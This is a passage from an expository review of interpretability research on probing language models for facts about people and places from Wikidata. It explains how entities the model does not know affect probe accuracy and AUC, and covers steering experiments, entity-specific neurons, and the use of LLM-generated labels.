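The researchers measured how steadily each component moved the answer using Spearman correlation, which is 1 only if every increase in the amount raises the answer. For Popper, component 5 moved the answer more steadily (0.98) than component 1, the most predictive direction (0.91). Across the 100 test people, the average for birth year was 0.84. Population scored lower, at 0.65, and its answers could jump implausibly. For the German town of Zittau, the answer went from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

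The directions also changed answers to questions about other properties. Moving activations along the birth-year direction shifted answers about latitude, with a correlation of 0.56. Moving them along the population direction had a higher correlation with answers about birth year (0.76) than with answers about population (0.65). Some of these directions may therefore partly represent "a larger number" rather than one property. Some side effects are reasonable, since people born later usually die later.

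Heinzerling and Inui argue that directions are more specific in the larger Llama 2 because the average effect on the intended property was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for side effects. But the nine intended effects in the paper's chart average about 0.74. The gap is therefore smaller than the text suggests, though still larger than in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the averages were 0.65 and 0.53.

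Later studies extended both lines of work. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) fitted PLS models with one and two components to birth years and populations in two newer Llama models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) dropped the assumption that a model arranges dates along a straight line. Its probe looks for smooth functions of the date or location that can be predicted from the activations, and the paper applied it to 29,503 artworks and 17,381 US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Curves suit properties such as longitude, because 179° east and 179° west are close together but are written as 179 and −179.

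*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) applied partial least squares (PLS) to questions that compare two people or places, such as which of two people was born first. It took birth years, death years and latitudes for 5,000 Wikidata items, but first removed every item for which the model gave the wrong value.

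## Whether the model knows the fact that Wikidata records

Wikidata may correctly record Joan Hartwell as a politician, but if her name appeared only a few times in a language model's training data, the model may have no information about her. A probe for politicians then has nothing to detect at her name and can do no better than chance, which lowers its average score. To tell whether a low score comes from missing facts or a failure of the probe, researchers have to find out which people the model has information about.

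### How unknown people change a score

Suppose half the people in a test are politicians, and the model has information about a share k of the politicians and the same share of the others. The probe classifies all these known people correctly. It gives everyone else a middling output in no meaningful order, so it is right about half of them by luck. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

AUC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2

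The AUC falls more slowly because the ranking is random only for pairs in which both people are unknown. A known politician still ranks above every unknown person.

| Share of people known to the model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.98 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 70% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.68 |

An accuracy of 80% could come from a perfect probe and a model that knows 60% of the people, or from a model that knows everyone and a probe that misclassifies a fifth of them. Similarly, the AUC of 0.981 for politicians in the 2025 study of sparse autoencoders is compatible with a model that knows nothing about one politician in five, even if the surrounding text gave no clues.

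Including people the model doesn't recognise can also raise a probe's score. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the actors in a dataset but only 40% of the researchers. A probe that predicts "actor" for every familiar name and "researcher" for every unfamiliar one correctly labels 90% of the actors and 60% of the researchers. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, even though it doesn't detect occupation.

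### A signal for familiar names

Some models seem to have a general signal of this kind. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it using names and facts from Wikidata.

| Kind of entity | Number | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, date of birth, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, length, cast |
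| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to complete statements of these facts, and accepted answers that roughly matched Wikidata's. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the other entities.

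The researchers acknowledge that a model can guess some facts. The rule is also more lenient for films than for players, because the model gets six chances to be right about each film and three about each player. If each guess independently had a 20% chance of being right, a model that knew nothing would be counted as knowing 34% of the films and 10% of the players.

Next, they searched sparse autoencoders for latents that separate the two groups. Each latent's score was the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse. They calculated this score separately for each of the four kinds of entity and chose the latents with the highest minimum score, which excluded latents that worked only for films. In Gemma 2 2B, one chosen latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and the other on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best latents were in the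 middle layers.

The researchers then tested the models on the titles of 283 songs released after their training data ended. The latent for unknown entities was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The latent for known entities was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. New songs can reuse old titles, but these figures still suggest that one latent is too unreliable to sort individual people into known and unknown.

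Familiar names are also easier to predict from the preceding text, so the latents might simply respond to predictable words. On ordinary web text, the researchers found almost no correlation between the latents' activity and each token's predictability, although tokens that activated the latent for unknown entities tended to be less predictable. Predictability is therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal. However, the latents are active on only about 0.5% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, so a correlation over all tokens could miss a relationship that exists among names.

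### Steering refusals and invented answers

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the signal affects what a model does by asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a latent's direction, at about twice the activations' usual size, to the activations at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the question. Adding the direction for unknown entities made the model decline almost every question, for all four kinds of entity. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

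Adding the direction for known entities reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up a fact about him when the direction was added. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction for known entities didn't reduce refusals at all.

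Steering this strongly can also damage the output. Gemma 2 2B got none of the tested facts about the player Leo Barnhorst right, and without steering it gave Berlin as his birthplace. At strengths of 200 to 400 it declined to answer, but at 800 it misnamed him "Leo Barnhart" and described him as a footballer.

The researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads that move facts from a name to the end of the question. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the direction for unknown entities to a known name reduced their attention to it. In one example, steering made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The facts about him were presumably still in the weights, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Researchers who use questions to test which people a model knows should count refusals separately from wrong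 answers.

### Testing recall before assigning a label

A model reading a passage about someone's occupation can draw on both what it learned in training and clues in the text. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) introduces AttriWiki, a dataset in which each answer should have only one possible source. It uses Wikipedia passages, not Wikidata statements, and labels each answer by its source rather than by a property such as occupation.

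1. GPT-4o-mini picks up to three named entities from each passage.
2. The model under study tries to name each entity without seeing the passage, using three kinds of prompt. One right answer is enough to count the entity as known.
3. For a known entity, GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to answer from memory. For an unknown one, the name stays and a different entity disappears.
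4. The passage ends with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and the researchers record the activations as the model answers.

The researchers applied this to about 20,000 Wikipedia pages and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled roughly half of the entities, which produced 24,336 to 27,244 examples per model. A linear probe that combined all layers distinguished memory from context with an average F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the entity's name. The training and test data came from different Wikipedia articles.

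Classifiers given only the text of the passages, without the model's activations, could also predict whether an entity was known, with an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68. Passages for known entities used more words for countries and nationalities, while those for unknown entities more often contained "born in" or the names of towns. A dataset of obscure and famous politicians would probably contain similar cues.

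When an answer could come from either the model's memory or the passage, AttriWiki's probe attributed it to the passage 87.1% of the time. If models treat occupation passages the same way, a clue such as "Senator" may often outweigh what the model learned about the person in training. But AttriWiki probes the model as it produces an answer, so the figure may not apply to activations at a name in the middle of a text.

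The three-prompt test is deliberately generous because Brink and colleagues wanted to avoid treating an entity as unknown when the model could recall it. Such an example would have two possible sources. The test works for names, which are hard to guess, but it would work badly for a choice among six occupations. A model that guessed at random would be right at least once in three attempts for 42% of people. Requiring three right answers would cut this to 0.5%, but only if the guesses were independent. A model that outputs "politician" whenever it can't recall the occupation would pass for every politician. It would be safer to test recall with something harder to guess, such as the person's year of birth.

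### Neurons for individual entities

A model may be unable to recall a particular fact about a famous entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) studied 200 popular entities, including Barack Obama, Paris and Michael Jackson. They used questions from PopQA, a dataset that Mallen and colleagues built from Wikidata in 2022.

The researchers looked for neurons that identify one entity regardless of what a prompt asks about it. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" through each model, and measured how far every MLP neuron's activation at the end of the name was from its usual level, in standard deviations (z). They ranked the neurons by

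stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores high only if it responds strongly and its response changes little between prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-ranked neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

They then reversed the sign of each neuron's activation. For Obama, this cut a normalised measure of recall from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing the chosen neuron had a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. The ablations in the 2023 study of Wikidata facts failed, but they targeted neurons that responded to a property shared by many people, such as being a politician.

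The researchers asked two questions about each of the 131 entities. When the question included the entity's name, the model ranked the start of a right answer among its top five tokens only 109 times out of 262 (41.6%). Some failures may come from the wording of the questions or from right answers that the test didn't accept. Even so, choosing famous people isn't enough to ensure that the model can produce the fact being tested.

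The researchers next replaced the name with "X" in the 109 questions the model could answer. They set the activations there to an average over entities and switched on the neuron for the missing entity. The model then succeeded on 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron or none. They chose how strongly to activate the neuron separately for each entity, which may have inflated the 63.3% figure.

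The neurons mostly stayed the same when the researchers misspelled Obama's name or wrote "Paris" in other languages, which suggests they respond to more than one string of letters. But Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. At least some of the neurons therefore seem to respond to part of a name rather than one entity. Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects in most of the other six models they tested.

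### Labels written by another language model

Researchers can start with facts that a model is very likely to know, instead of taking labels from Wikidata and then checking what the model knows. For *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, generate people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, along with their attributes. They aimed for about 2,000 entities per category.

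Claude produced the entities in batches of up to 50. The prompt asked for well-known entities first and told Claude to leave out any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute. The researchers dropped entities with values such as "unknown" or "varies", and stopped early if a batch contained fewer than eight new names. A further filter, based on how the models split names into tokens, left 866 people. The probes covered seven of their attributes: occupation, gender, religion, main language, and city, country and century of birth.

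The paper's theory predicts that a model can store each fact about a person as a separate part of the activations, which a linear map can extract. The researchers tested this by training one linear probe per attribute to map the activations at a person's name to the vector the model uses to output the answer's first token. They ranked the model's whole vocabulary by similarity to the probe's prediction. The table gives averages over the seven attributes for people outside the probes' training data. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) averages scores of 1 for a right answer in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

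| Model | Right answer in first place, best layer | MRR before the first layer | MRR, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.8% | 0.437 | 0.644 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.5% | 0.415 | 0.672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.1% | 0.436 | 0.701 |
| Phi-4 | 65.6% | 0.437 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.9% | 0.465 | 0.707 |

These scores are far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but the middle column is surprisingly high. Its scores come from before the first layer, where the model has only a fixed vector for each token of the name. The probe can still do well there by learning common answers and using the form of the name, especially for gender and language. The gain from the middle column to the last is therefore better evidence of recalled facts than the final score. In Qwen3-14B, gender and country of birth were among the easier attributes and occupation among the harder ones.

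Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on facts from *T-REx*, which takes its values from Wikidata. They kept only facts for which a model already ranked the start of the right answer among its top three tokens. On three models, the probes put the right answer first for 53% to 55% of these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy was 86% for languages spoken but 57% for citizenship. Since the models could produce the answers, many of the failures must come from the probes rather than missing knowledge. But some facts that passed the filter may have been lucky guesses, because a model can rank "English" in its top three without having learned anything about the person.

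### Claude's labels compared with Wikidata's

The paper reports no comparison of Claude's values with an outside source, so their accuracy is unknown. Asking a model to omit doubtful cases should remove some errors, but not those it makes confidently. A wrong Wikidata value is easier to trace, because the statement has an edit history and often a reference. Claude supplies a single occupation for each person, which avoids the problem of Douglas Adams's eight occupations, but its choice is undocumented and another version of Claude might choose differently.

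The generated data is biased toward famous people much more than Wikidata, which covers millions of less famous people. The prompt asked for well-known people and required the names of each person's father, mother and main spouse, although the probes didn't use those names. This requirement probably excluded people who never married or whose parents are obscure.

The generated labels are also partly circular. Claude's training text presumably overlaps with that of the five models, so facts that Claude gives with confidence probably appear often in theirs too. If Claude and another model share a mistake, a probe that predicts it is scored as correct. The circularity is limited because none of the five is Claude, and because the *T-REx* test uses labels that no language model wrote. But that test keeps only facts each model could already produce, so it also favours well-known facts.

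The generated dataset is convenient for studying how a model arranges facts it almost certainly has. Wikidata is better for measuring how far a model's knowledge extends, because that requires people the model may not know. Researchers could check Claude's labels by looking up the 866 people in Wikidata and reading the sources wherever the two disagree.

### Choosing which people to keep

Researchers who use Wikidata can deal with unknown people in several ways, each of which changes what the score measures.

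| Method | Advantage | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only popular people | Cheap, and gives every model the same test | Over-represents the groups and occupations that attract attention |
| Keep only people the model can recall | Removes most missing facts | Favours guessable facts and differs between models |
| Keep everyone and report scores by popularity | Shows where performance falls | Groups can differ in more than popularity |

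A single popularity threshold might leave thousands of actors and only a few researchers. Taking the 1,000 most popular people in each occupation makes the groups equal in size, but the actors will still be more famous than the researchers, so a probe can predict occupation from the model's familiarity with a person. Matching the two groups on page views avoids this but discards the best-known actors.

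Filtering by recall can introduce a false clue, because unfamiliar names may remain in only one occupation. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people in each of six occupations, and the model knows half of each group and answers "politician" for everyone else. If researchers keep only the people whose occupation it names correctly, all 1,000 politicians remain, including 500 the model doesn't know, while each other group shrinks to the 500 it knows. A probe that labels only unfamiliar names as politicians then has perfect precision and an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for labelling everyone a politician. Testing recall with a different fact, such as year of birth, would prevent this.

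The recall filter also makes models harder to compare. If 2,000 people pass the filter for a small model and 4,500 pass for a large one, the large model's test includes many more obscure people, so it could score lower despite having more information. Using only people who pass for both models makes the comparison fair but limits the large model's test to the small model's easiest cases. A filter based on answers also excludes the people for whom a probe would be most informative, those whose facts are in the model's activations but not in its answers.

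Reporting scores separately for each popularity group keeps everyone in the dataset, but a difference between groups has several possible causes. Less popular people may have more wrong labels, for instance because of shared names, or may come from different countries or occupations. Testing recall for each person, without filtering on the result, helps separate these causes. In the following invented example, half the people in each group are politicians.

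| Popularity | People the model recalls | Probe accuracy on recalled people | Probe accuracy on the others | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 90% | 95% | 55% | 91% |
| Middle third | 60% | 95% | 55% | 79% |
| Bottom third | 20% | 95% | 55% | 63% |

Overall accuracy falls by 28 points, but accuracy on recalled people doesn't change, so the likely cause is that the model knows fewer of the obscure people. If accuracy on recalled people also fell, the cause might be wrong labels or facts that the probe fails to detect. Accuracy on people the model didn't recall is 55%, slightly better than chance, perhaps because some names hint at an occupation or because the recall test missed people the model does know.
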